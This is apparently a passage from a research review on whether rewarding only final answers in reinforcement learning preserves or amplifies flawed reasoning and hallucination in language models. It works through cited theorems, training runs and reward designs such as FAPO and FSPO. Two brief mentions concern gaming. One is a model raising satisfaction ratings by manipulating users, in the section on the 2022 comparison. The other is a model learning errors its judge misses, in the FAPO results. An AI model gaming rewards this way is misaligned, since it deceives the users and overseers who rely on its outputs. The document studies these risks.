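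Equal credit does matter for errors that don't harm the answer. If the model always recovers from a mistake later in the trace, then Q = V and the expected change is zero, so an outcome reward does not tend to remove the mistake, however serious it is mathematically.

### Why the flawed share can stay constant

Sound traces can become more common while the flawed share of right answers does not move at all. The reason lies in a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The usual objective is to maximise

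expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this stage of training and π is the model after it. KL measures how much their probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Imagine first that training can adjust the probability of every trace separately. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of a trace y, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero:

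R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the same for all traces. With a reward of 1 or 0, training multiplies the probability of every right-answer trace by e^(1/β)/Z and that of every wrong-answer trace by 1/Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model's own distribution restricted to outputs that pass the check. Among those outputs, the relative probabilities stay as they were.

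The application to flawed positives is a derivation made here, not a result from either paper. Let F be the probability of a flawed positive before training and S that of a sound trace with a right answer. Training multiplies both by the same factor c, so the flawed share afterwards is

cF / (cF + cS) = F / (F + S)

which is what it was before. For the unfamiliar question, a penalty of about β = 0.39 gives an accuracy of 90%:

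| | Before training | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Sound trace, right answer | 27% | 59% |
| Unsound trace, right answer | 14% | 31% |
| Sound trace, wrong answer | 3% | 0.5% |
| Unsound trace, wrong answer | 56% | 9.5% |
| Sound traces, as a share of all | 30% | 60% |
| Flawed positives, as a share of right answers | 34% | 34% |

Wen and colleagues' conclusion holds, since the share of sound traces doubles. But flawed positives, which are correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, also more than double as a share of all responses. Even at perfect accuracy, 34% of responses would still have flawed reasoning.

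Wen and colleagues instead argue that, as training continues, unsound traces will reach the right answer less and less often, which will widen the gap between a and b and speed up the improvement. In the table, b rises from 0.20 to 0.76 because the unsound traces that remain are mostly the ones with right answers, so the gap narrows from 0.70 to 0.23.

GRPO's normalisation doesn't change the argument. For a given question and group, the advantage takes only two values, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, so the common factor still cancels. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes the optimal GRPO policy in terms of the binary reward and proves that under repeated updates the chance of success converges to a value above the reference model's. This guarantee concerns only the final answer, which is correct in both sound traces and flawed positives.

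The share of right answers with flawed reasoning stays constant only within each question. Across a set of questions, it can shift without any change in how training treats unsound traces. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time, with a flawed share of 5%, and a hard one 10% of the time, with a flawed share of 60%. Across both questions, 10.5% of right answers have flawed reasoning. If training brings both to perfect accuracy without changing either share, the combined figure rises to 32.5%, because the hard question now supplies half of the right answers. A rise in the overall share is therefore weak evidence that rewarding only the answer favors bad reasoning, and the shares need to be compared within each question instead.

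Some developers leave out the drift penalty, which makes the prediction less stable. As Dymetman points out, the reward alone does not favour one right-answer trace over another, so a model that always wrote the same flawed positive would earn the maximum. Even with a penalty, a real network may be unable to represent the ideal optimum, and Dymetman argues that a weak penalty then pushes it towards a handful of outputs. He illustrates this with a tiny model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. It is rewarded when the first and last tokens match, as they do in nine sequences. Each token can depend only on the one before it, so the model has no direct way to match the last token to the first. Three of the nine sequences took 97% of the probability with β at 0.2, and a single sequence took 97% with β at 0.1.

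In Rad and colleagues' model, which has no drift penalty, the rewarded type of response that was most common at the start eventually takes over. That type can be flawed even when a > b. Suppose that the sound right-answer traces for the unfamiliar question use three different methods, at 9% each, while the flawed positives all use one shortcut, at 14%. The shortcut takes over, and the flawed share of right-answer traces rises from 34% to 100%. If the sound traces all use one method, at 27%, that method takes over and the flawed share falls to zero.

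### When the valid step generalises

These calculations of the flawed share all treat traces, or types of trace, as separate options. A real network computes them all from the same parameters, so making one trace more likely affects others. In the problem about Alice and Bob, rewarding solutions with the right count of sets could make that count more likely in rollouts that would otherwise have used the wrong one, which would lower the flawed share.

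Rewarding only the answer can reasonably be expected to favor valid reasoning, because a valid method works on many questions. A wrong count that happens to give the right answer on one problem will usually fail on the next, and training will then make it less likely. But some unsound habits also work on many questions, such as checking a few small cases and guessing the pattern. Whether valid methods or these habits spread further depends on the network and the questions it trains on, and can't be determined from the reward formula alone.

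Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analyze this for one simple task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The model receives a starting point and the links of two separate chains in jumbled order, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. If the links are 1→5, 4→6, 3→1 and 6→2 and the starting point is 4, the right answer is 2 and the efficient trace is "6, 2". The reward depends only on the final point. A trace that jumps from 4 to 1 in the other chain, then back to 6 and on to 2, gets the same reward, so it is a flawed positive.

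The task needs intermediate steps because, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer (the type of network behind nearly all language models) with a fixed number of layers can solve it for every chain length in a single step. But a model can earn high reward without reasoning efficiently. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct a model that moves back and forth along the right chain for an arbitrarily long time and still nearly always finishes at the right end.

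Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training nevertheless leads to the efficient procedure if the data contain enough easy examples. An example is easy if its starting point lies within some fixed number of steps of the end. If a fraction c of the training examples are easy, then for chains of length n the model learns to take a correct forward step with probability at least 1 − ε, in a training time that grows no faster than n²/(cε²). This holds for any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training. The proof also requires a gap in difficulty between easy and hard examples, though they think this is an artefact of their method, since training succeeds without the gap in their experiments.

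If every example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's traces stay almost the same as their initial form for a training time that grows exponentially with n.

Wen and colleagues' symbols help to explain the failure. A full forward walk always gives the right answer, so a = 1. Once a trace has made a long jump, both chain ends are equally likely, so b = 1/2. The condition a > b therefore holds even where training fails. But p, the probability of a full forward walk, is tiny when the walk is long, because every step must avoid a jump. If each step had an 80% chance of avoiding one, a two-step walk would succeed 64% of the time and a thirty-step walk 0.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues' theorem gives the direction of the update but not how long the improvement will take.

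Easy examples solve this by rewarding one or two valid steps almost in isolation. The learned step then carries over to long chains, because in this model the same few parameters control forward, backward and chain-switching steps everywhere. The constant-share calculation leaves out this generalisation, which here drives the flawed share towards zero.

The proof covers a single-layer network with a simplified form of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. The network must also start with a slight preference for forward over backward steps, which represents what a model would learn in pretraining. So even in this favourable case, the reward amplifies a tendency the model already had.

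Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on systems of equations in which each variable depends on others. The reward depended on the final answer and the format. They tested each version on problems at the highest of 15 levels of complexity:

| Training problems | Accuracy on the hardest problems |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
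| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on levels 1 to 10, which included no problems of the hardest kind, did far better than the model trained only on those problems. Training only on very simple problems also failed. In a version where the relevant variables form a single chain, a language model annotated 100 correct solutions and labeled 98 as following the efficient procedure step by step. These solutions came from the model after training, so the figure doesn't by itself show how much the share with flawed reasoning fell.

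Both tasks are well suited to outcome rewards. The chains are random, so there is no answer to recall, and an efficient procedure works every time. With competition problems, a model may be able to recall the answer, and there may be no efficient procedure that always works.

### From slow learning to hallucination

The claim that outcome rewards increase hallucination needs a separate argument, because a trace can contain a false statement even when its logic is valid. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) offers three theorems to support the claim. Li and Ng wanted to explain why the reasoning models in six pairs of released models hallucinated more than their counterparts on three tests.

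Li and Ng's first theorem concerns noise in the updates. Let q be the chance of a right answer. In the simplest form of policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, a wrong answer produces no update and a right answer produces an update g. The update therefore has mean qg and variance q(1 − q)‖g‖². This variance is largest at q = 0.5 and approaches zero as q does, so Li and Ng are wrong to call it extremely high when q is small. As they acknowledge in the proof, the noise grows relative to the mean. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is √((1 − q)/q), which is 1 when q = 0.5 and about 10 when q = 0.01.

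So learning is slow and erratic on hard questions. But this noise averages to zero, and it pushes the model towards false statements no more than towards true ones. The theorem does not include the further assumption that erratic updates damage facts stored in the same parameters. Yao and colleagues' comparison gives that assumption little support, since the model whose parameters changed by far the most gained accuracy.

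The second theorem is about entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different responses. Li and Ng argue that a model must keep its entropy above some minimum, or it will never try the responses that would earn a reward, and that high entropy makes hallucinated outputs more likely. But the minimum is a condition for learning to succeed, and it doesn't imply that training raises or even maintains entropy. A model that always gives the same right answer has zero entropy and the maximum reward. In Dymetman's three-token example, entropy fell from about 3.1 to 0.04 as the penalty weakened. Entropy could explain an increase in hallucination only if it were higher after training than before and the extra variety consisted of false claims, not different wordings or methods.

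Their third theorem describes a model that is certain of a wrong answer. It never samples the right one, so it never earns a reward and the update is always zero. The mathematics is correct for exact certainty, but a language model always assigns some probability to other answers. This makes little difference if the right answer has a probability of one in a million, since only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 rollouts would then contain it.

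This account explains well how an outcome reward can preserve an error, but not where the error came from. A wrong answer gets no reward, so the reward on that question does not train the model to become certain of it. The certainty must come from pretraining, fine-tuning or the side effects of training on other questions. The account also fits awkwardly with the second theorem, which attributes the problem to too little certainty.

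The theorems fit Li and Ng's own measurements only loosely. Four of the six reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so unstable reward updates could have affected those four only through the DeepSeek-R1 traces used to train them.

A more basic problem is that the theorems classify responses only as right or wrong, so an honest "I don't know" counts as wrong. If a model replaced every "I don't know" with a fabricated answer, and all of those answers were wrong, neither q nor the expected reward would change.

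## Measurements of invalid steps during reinforcement learning

In theory, rewarding only the answer could lower the flawed share, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how well valid methods generalise. Measuring the actual effect requires grading one model's traces at several points in its training. Ding and colleagues did this and found that the flawed share hardly changed, while Wen and colleagues, using a larger model, found that it fell slowly.

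### A flawed share that stayed near 30%

Ding and colleagues first tested three models before any further training: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics; Llama 3.3 70B Instruct; and Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. They took problems from DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 mathematics questions, and used Qwen3-32B as the judge. Depending on the model, between 20% and 40% of the responses with correct answers contained an invalid step. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not yet received any outcome reward from this training, so that reward cannot have caused the invalid steps in its responses.

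They also sorted the problems by how often a model got them right. Flawed positives were most common on problems with low accuracy and much rarer on problems with high accuracy. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that a model learns to reach an answer first by a shortcut and later by a valid route, and they call flawed positives "stepping stones". But the sorting compares hard problems with easy ones at a single point in time, so it doesn't show the model moving from a shortcut to a valid solution on any one problem.

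In a more direct test, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Accuracy rose steadily, while the flawed share stayed at around 30%.

The flat overall share is slightly odd given the sorting. If each problem's flawed share had fallen as the problem became easier for the model, the overall share should have fallen as accuracy rose. If each problem had kept its own flawed share, as in the idealised calculation for a model trained with a drift penalty, the overall share should have risen as hard problems supplied more of the right answers. Perhaps the share fell somewhat within each problem, and the growing proportion of right answers from hard problems offset that fall. This is a guess, because Ding and colleagues don't report the share for each problem during training.

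### Penalising flawed positives

A constant share could mean that the reward did not push the model to improve its reasoning, or that the model could not improve it. Ding and colleagues tested this by changing the reward. In a first trial, Qwen3-32B checked the rollouts with correct answers during training, and those with flawed reasoning received the same −1 as wrong answers. The trained model's score on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first than with the ordinary outcome reward, but ended much higher.

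The method they settled on, flawed-aware policy optimization (FAPO), has a milder penalty:

R = 1 if the answer is right and the judge finds no flaw

R = 1 − λ if the answer is right but the judge finds a flaw

R = −1 if the answer is wrong

The default is λ = 1, so a flawed positive earns 0. GRPO still compares each reward with the group mean. If α is the share of sound right-answer rollouts in the group and β is the share of wrong answers, the mean with λ = 1 is α − β. A flawed positive therefore has a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and a negative one when they are fewer. For other values of λ, the sign changes when α/β passes 2/λ − 1. The penalty therefore starts to discourage flawed positives as the model improves, without a manual schedule.

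Two hypothetical groups of four rollouts illustrate the switch. The early group, like the four rollouts for the problem about Alice and Bob, has one sound solution, one flawed positive and two wrong answers. The later group has two sound solutions, one flawed positive and one wrong answer.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage, early group | Advantage, later group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 1 | +1.51 | +0.90 |
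| Flawed positive | 0 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −0.90 | −1.51 |

With an ordinary outcome reward, the flawed positive would get +1 in the early group and +0.58 in the later one, the same as the sound solutions.

Qwen3-32B is too slow to check every rollout, so Ding and colleagues trained a smaller judge with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on solutions that reached the right answer but in which Qwen3-32B had marked a first error, keeping only those where three separate markings agreed. The judge received a reward of +1 or −1 for its verdict and lost up to a point for placing the error too far from the marked position. On labelled solutions from ProcessBench, a public test, the judge caught 91.4% of the flawed responses, and 87.5% of the responses it flagged were flawed.

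The fullest results are for Qwen2.5-32B, which they trained once with the outcome reward and once with FAPO. Each cell gives the outcome-reward figure first:

| Test | Accuracy | Flawed share, by judge | Flawed responses, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% → 42.4% | 15.5% → 7.1% | 4 of 20 → 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% → 33.5% | 10.9% → 1.7% | 1 of 20 → 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 51.0% → 53.1% | 45.7% → 42.0% | 10 of 20 → 7 of 20 |
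| AMC (mathematics) | 85.0% → 91.6% | | |
| MATH (mathematics) | 72.8% → 74.6% | | |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6% → 33.6% | | |

Accuracy improved on all six tests, so the penalty did not reduce flawed reasoning at the expense of correct answers. The measured shares of flawed responses are less certain, because Qwen3-32B measured them and had also supplied the labels for the judge used in training. A model rewarded when that judge found no flaws may have learned to make errors that both judges miss. Checks by hand guard against this, and they found fewer flaws after FAPO on all three tests, but the samples were small. In total, people found flaws in 15 of 60 responses after ordinary training and 9 of 60 after FAPO, a difference that could well be chance.

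The share barely changed on GPQA-Diamond, where a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The training problems were all mathematical, so training never penalised the model for guesses of this kind.

FAPO also made the traces shorter. The judge looks for the earliest error in a response, which may be one the model later corrects. Ding and colleagues also regard heavy reliance on self-correction as a kind of flaw. So part of the improvement may be fewer false starts, which are less worrying than answers with no valid support.

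The 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 with no penalty on flawed positives. Stronger penalties raised the score to 34.6 when the advantage of flawed positives turned negative at α/β = 2, to 36.8 at α/β = 1 and to 39.6 at α/β = 1/2. The paper lists the corresponding values of λ as 1/3, 1 and −1/3, but its own formula gives 2/3, 1 and 4/3. A negative λ would also reward flawed positives more than sound solutions, so 1/3 and −1/3 look like misprints. The earliest switch worked best, which counts somewhat against the idea that models need flawed positives as stepping stones. Flawed positives may still help at the very start, since the first trial, which penalised them fully from the beginning, slowed early progress.

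In another experiment, Ding and colleagues scored each response by the proportion of its steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write down only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest. Accuracy improved for a while and then stalled. Jumps in the reasoning became common, which shows that a process reward can encourage the kind of flaw it is meant to remove.

### Pass@K and CoT-Pass@K

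Another way to look for changes in reasoning is to give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K sampled responses has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K, which Wen and colleagues introduced, is the chance that at least one has both a right answer and a valid trace. To estimate them, researchers sample G responses, of which C have the right answer and D have the right answer and a valid trace:

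Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

The fraction in each formula is the chance that a draw of K of the G responses includes no success. Suppose two of eight responses have the right answer and only one of those has a valid trace. Then Pass@4 is 79% and CoT-Pass@4 is 50%.

The new measure was a reply to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, one 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead with 128 attempts. In a training run that Yue and colleagues did themselves, accuracy on the training problems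 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (Pass@256) fell. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model's existing solutions more likely but does not add new ones.

Wen and colleagues object that Pass@K gives full credit for answers that are correct by luck, which become more likely when a model has 1,024 attempts. One of their examples is an AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than the square of the diagonal BD for every such rhombus. Qwen2.5-32B treated the rhombus as a square, which would make the squared diagonal 960. It then misplaced a corner, which halved the result to 480, the correct answer.

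One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. A judge model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checked every trace three times, and the study reports results for traces that passed at least one check, at least two, or all three. On ordinary Pass@K, the base model caught up with or overtook the trained model. On CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to pass the judge's checks, the trained model stayed ahead on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised the solutions.

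The trained model improved much less over the base model on the other three tests. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model already found valid solutions within a few attempts, either because the problems were easy or because it had seen them before. On Minerva, the trained model was no better than the base model. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the training problems were purely mathematical and had whole-number answers, whereas Minerva's answers take many forms.

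CoT-Pass@K measures whether a model can reach a right answer with a valid trace in K attempts, not the flawed share. At K = 1, it equals accuracy multiplied by the valid share (the proportion of right answers with valid traces), so it can rise just because accuracy does. At K = 1,024, a problem counts as solved if one right answer has a valid trace, even if all the other right answers have flawed traces. The AIME results show that the base model solved some problems only by reasoning the judge rejected, but they don't show how often the trained model's right answers came from sound reasoning.

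### A valid share that rose slowly

Wen and colleagues tracked the share of valid reasoning during training. They retrained DAPO-Qwen-32B from its published recipe, which took more than two weeks on 32 processors, and graded rollouts during the run. Their copy reached an accuracy of about 44%, somewhat below the original developers' result of over 50%. They classed a training question as easy if the base model had answered it correctly at least once in 64 attempts, and as hard otherwise.

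The average valid share rose slowly from the first steps of training onward, for both easy and hard questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the valid share.

Wen and colleagues take this result as support for their theorem that GRPO favours sound traces if they lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do. The result goes further than the theorem, which allows the share of right answers reached through flawed reasoning to stay constant. The rise in the share reached through valid reasoning suggests that valid methods carried over to other questions better than invalid shortcuts did.

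They also report that CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 training steps. This is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy was rising at the same time.

### Valid traces in the base model

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about luck and read some of the traces themselves. They took the problems that a model answered correctly at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts, and looked for a valid trace among those that reached the right answer.

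| Test | Base model: problems with at least one valid trace | Trained model: problems with at least one valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

They left out a seventh AIME problem for the base model because the model's trace skipped steps and they could not decide whether the trace was valid.

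On these numbers, base models can use valid reasoning to solve most of the hard problems they get right. But the comparison between base and trained models is imprecise because each model has its own list of hard problems. A problem that the trained model found easy would be missing from its list, however good the reasoning. The test also requires only one valid trace among many right answers, so a model could pass even if 90% of those traces were flawed.

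The AIME 2024 result is still hard to reconcile with the gap that Wen and colleagues found on the same test. Their judge may have been stricter than the hand checks, since its instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors. A base model may write terse solutions that a mathematician would accept but the judge would reject. Alternatively, there may have been too few hand checks, because the table covers six of the 30 problems for each model.

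Lucky guesses are less of a problem in programming, because a program rarely passes all its tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover there, with the starting models (instruction-tuned rather than base models in this case) catching up after many attempts, so lucky guesses can't explain all of the crossover. Wen and colleagues reply that another trained model kept its lead on a newer set of programming problems. Whether training adds new solutions therefore seems to depend on the model and the problems. Neither group's programming results measure invalid steps, since a working program can follow a faulty explanation.

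### Wrong steps in right answers

All these measurements label a whole trace valid or flawed. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, counted individual steps instead. They sampled 1,000 solutions to DAPO-Math problems from Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off, and a judge model marked each step. The published counts cover 997 of the solutions:

| Answer | Trace | Responses | Steps | Wrong steps |
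|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All steps correct | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right | At least one wrong step | 194 | 916 | 350 |
| Wrong | All steps correct | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong | At least one wrong step | 591 | 3,151 | 1,630 |

An outcome reward would have reinforced the 18.2% of steps that were wrong in responses with right answers, and discouraged the 49.9% of steps that were correct in responses with wrong answers. Exactly half of the responses with right answers contained flawed reasoning ("flawed positives").

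Xie and colleagues use these figures to argue for rewarding steps separately, but the same counts suggest that an outcome reward favors correct reasoning on average. The final answer was right in 92% of the 212 responses with only correct steps and in 25% of the 785 with at least one wrong step. These are the two quantities in Wen and colleagues' condition. Similarly, 49% of the correct steps were in responses with right answers, compared with 18% of the wrong steps. However, the condition applies to each problem separately, while these counts mix easy and hard problems. This mixing widens the gap between the percentages, because sound reasoning and right answers are both more likely on easy problems.

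The percentages also depend on the judge's instructions. Xie and colleagues told it to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a step that followed logically from an earlier mistake would count as correct even if the mistake had made it worthless. The 18.2% figure therefore probably understates how much of the reasoning in right-answer responses depends on an error. Some of the "correct" steps in wrong-answer responses are also correct deductions from a false result, and discouraging those does little harm.

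### Why one flawed share fell and another did not

Ding and colleagues and Wen and colleagues trained on the same problems with closely related versions of GRPO, so the data and algorithm probably don't explain their different results. The difference between the models is a more obvious explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is small and specialised in mathematics, while Qwen2.5-32B is a larger general model. The larger model may be better at applying a valid method from one problem to another. It may also have had more room to improve, if it started with less practice at writing complete solutions. Ding and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B, and its flawed share after training was 15.5% on AIME 2024 and 10.9% on AIME 2025. Without figures for the same tests before training, these results don't show whether the share fell.

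The two teams also used different judges, and judges vary widely in how many responses they flag as flawed. In Ding and colleagues' test of judges, for every 100 responses that were actually flawed, Qwen3-32B flagged about 107, Qwen3-4B-Instruct about 141, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct about 76. The last two would therefore give flawed shares that differ by almost a factor of two for the same responses.

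A judge that is always too strict by the same factor would still show a falling share as falling, though. The choice of judge changes the trend only if the judge's errors change as the traces do. This could easily happen with missing steps. In one flawed positive from Qwen3-1.7B, the written solution assumes that two equations share the root 1 because this "simplifies the algebra". The root is 1, but proving it takes several more lines. If the model learned to include those lines during training, a judge that counts omissions as errors would report an improvement, while one that looks only for false statements would report no change.

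The two results may also be compatible because they weight easy and hard questions differently. Wen and colleagues calculated the valid share for each question and averaged it over questions. Ding and colleagues seem to have counted flawed positives among all right-answer rollouts together, which gives a question more weight as the model gets better at it. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard question, the pooled flawed share tripled although neither question's own share changed, and the average over the two questions would have stayed at 32.5%. If the flawed share within each question had fallen a little, the average would have fallen while the pooled share rose or stayed level.

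The same run could therefore show a constant share by one measure and a falling share by the other. Either team could check this by calculating the other's measure from its own rollouts.

### What training did to the errors

Ding and colleagues' training run is mainly evidence that reinforcement learning preserved existing errors. Flawed positives, which are right answers reached through flawed reasoning, were already common in the base model and made up about the same share of right answers at the end of training. Training amplified them in the sense that right answers became more frequent, so flawed positives also became more frequent among all responses. In the FAPO experiments, a different reward seems to have reduced the flawed share while improving accuracy. The outcome reward was therefore partly responsible for the errors that remained, although it did not introduce them.

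Wen and colleagues' run fits the explanation that training removed some errors and preserved the rest. Their hard questions are the best place in these studies to look for errors that training created, because the base model gave no right answers to them in 64 attempts and so produced no flawed positives. Any flawed positives from the trained model on these questions were new only in that they combined invalid steps with a right answer. The same steps may already have been present in responses that ended in wrong answers, and training may only have made them end in right ones. Checking this would require looking for those steps in the base model's failed attempts.

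Yue and colleagues' checks are about valid traces, so they can't show whether training created or amplified invalid ones. Xie and colleagues' count covers one model at one moment, so it can't distinguish between the three possibilities either. It does show that half of that model's right answers already contained a wrong step, a share that would have persisted if further reinforcement learning had raised accuracy without changing the mix of right answers.

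## Experiments that change the reward

The flawed share can change during training because of the reward, the choice of problems or the model's growing skill, and a single training run can't separate these causes. Training the same model on the same problems with different rewards comes much closer to isolating the reward's effect. Ding and colleagues did this with their penalty on flawed positives, but the approach is older than today's reasoning models.

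### The 2022 comparison on school mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. People marked the first major mistake in each solution to school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The paper's "trace error" is the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step, which is the same measure as the flawed share.

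For outcome supervision, the researchers showed the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They fine-tuned the model on the solutions with correct final answers, then repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they fine-tuned it on the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one.

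| Training | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome training from five examples | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then outcome training | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Outcome training from five examples | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward-model training from five examples | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
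| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then outcome training | Reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward-model training | Reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

With majority voting, outcome and process supervision gave similar accuracy, but the trace error rate was 19.8% with outcome supervision and 11.4% with process supervision. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer, 12.

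These two models differ in more than their reward, because one imitated about 7,000 human solutions and the other saw only five. A closer test adds outcome training to the fine-tuned model. Trace error then rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, or one or two more flawed solutions among the 200 that people checked. When solutions were selected with a reward model, trace error fell from 4.4% to 3.7%. Both changes are far smaller than the disagreement between the people marking the steps. The 11.4% figure would be 4.8% if two markers had to agree on a mistake and 18.0% if one was enough. So outcome training seems to have preserved the fine-tuned model's errors, as in Ding and colleagues' much later run.

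Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its labels came only from checking final answers, yet its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps more often (85% of the time) than with those labels (77%). They suspect that a language model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer.

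They then used this reward model, instead of the answer check, to choose the solutions to train on. Trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, although neither run used human marks for individual steps. So even when only the right answers are available for training, trace error depends on how training uses them.

Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because in mathematics wrong steps usually lead to a wrong answer. If the outcome is a user's satisfaction rating, for example, a model may raise it by manipulating the user. A reward model trained on such ratings could then learn to favour manipulation.

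### Li and Ng's twelve models

Li and Ng support their theorems about hallucination with experiments of their own, in a paper that also appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025). They began with twelve released models in six pairs. The tests were TruthfulQA and the Chinese HalluQA, where a judge model decides whether answers are truthful, and HaluEval-QA, where the model chooses the factually correct answer from two candidates. Three of the pairs show the pattern, with higher scores better:

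| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| R1 distillation, Qwen 7B | 6.9% | 11.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% | 36.7% | 12.2% |
| R1 distillation, Llama 8B | 8.8% | 14.6% | 4.6% |

The largest drops are in the distilled Qwen model. Like the other three distilled models in the comparison, it had no reinforcement learning of its own, so its results are better evidence about imitation than about rewards.

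The HaluEval-QA scores also seem to be a poor measure of knowledge. A model that guessed at random between the two candidates would score about 50%, so ignorance alone can't explain a score of 11.6%. Some responses may have been cut off by the length limit or given the answer in a format the scoring didn't accept.

Li and Ng then drew 200 HaluEval-QA questions at random from those that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. They read R1's responses and sorted them by the source of the error. The most common error was a wrong intermediate step, followed by a wrong answer after correct reasoning. In other responses, R1 had written enough to settle the question but kept reasoning and abandoned the right answer, which Li and Ng call overthinking. The remaining cases included incomplete responses.

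Li and Ng suggest that outcome rewards may be responsible, since these rewards ignore the intermediate steps. But all 200 responses in the sample ended in a wrong answer, which an outcome reward does not reinforce. Their explanation would be best tested on responses that reach a right answer after a false step, and the sample has none. A false step before a wrong answer does not indicate any particular cause, since a model can make one after any kind of training.

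### Checking each sentence against evidence

Li and Ng's proposed remedy is factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO). Each training question comes with passages from Wikipedia, and a separate model checks every sentence of the trace against them. Sentence j gets a score f_j of 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. With N sentences, the reward for the whole response is

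R = R_answer + (f₁ + … + f_N) / N

where R_answer is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO turns R into an advantage A as usual, and FSPO then adjusts A for each sentence:

supported sentence: |A|

contradicted sentence: −|A|

neither: A

Suppose a response with a right answer has an advantage of +1 but gives a false birth year for a film director. Plain GRPO would reinforce the false sentence along with the others, while FSPO gives that sentence's tokens an advantage of −1. In a response with a wrong answer and an advantage of −1, FSPO gives +1 to the tokens of a sentence that the passages support, so training doesn't penalize true statements for a mistake elsewhere.

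This gives the model something to learn from only if the responses in a group have different rewards, since otherwise A is zero. The factuality scores will usually differ in practice, but Li and Ng's formula doesn't support their claim that the model always has something to learn from when a sentence is supported or contradicted.

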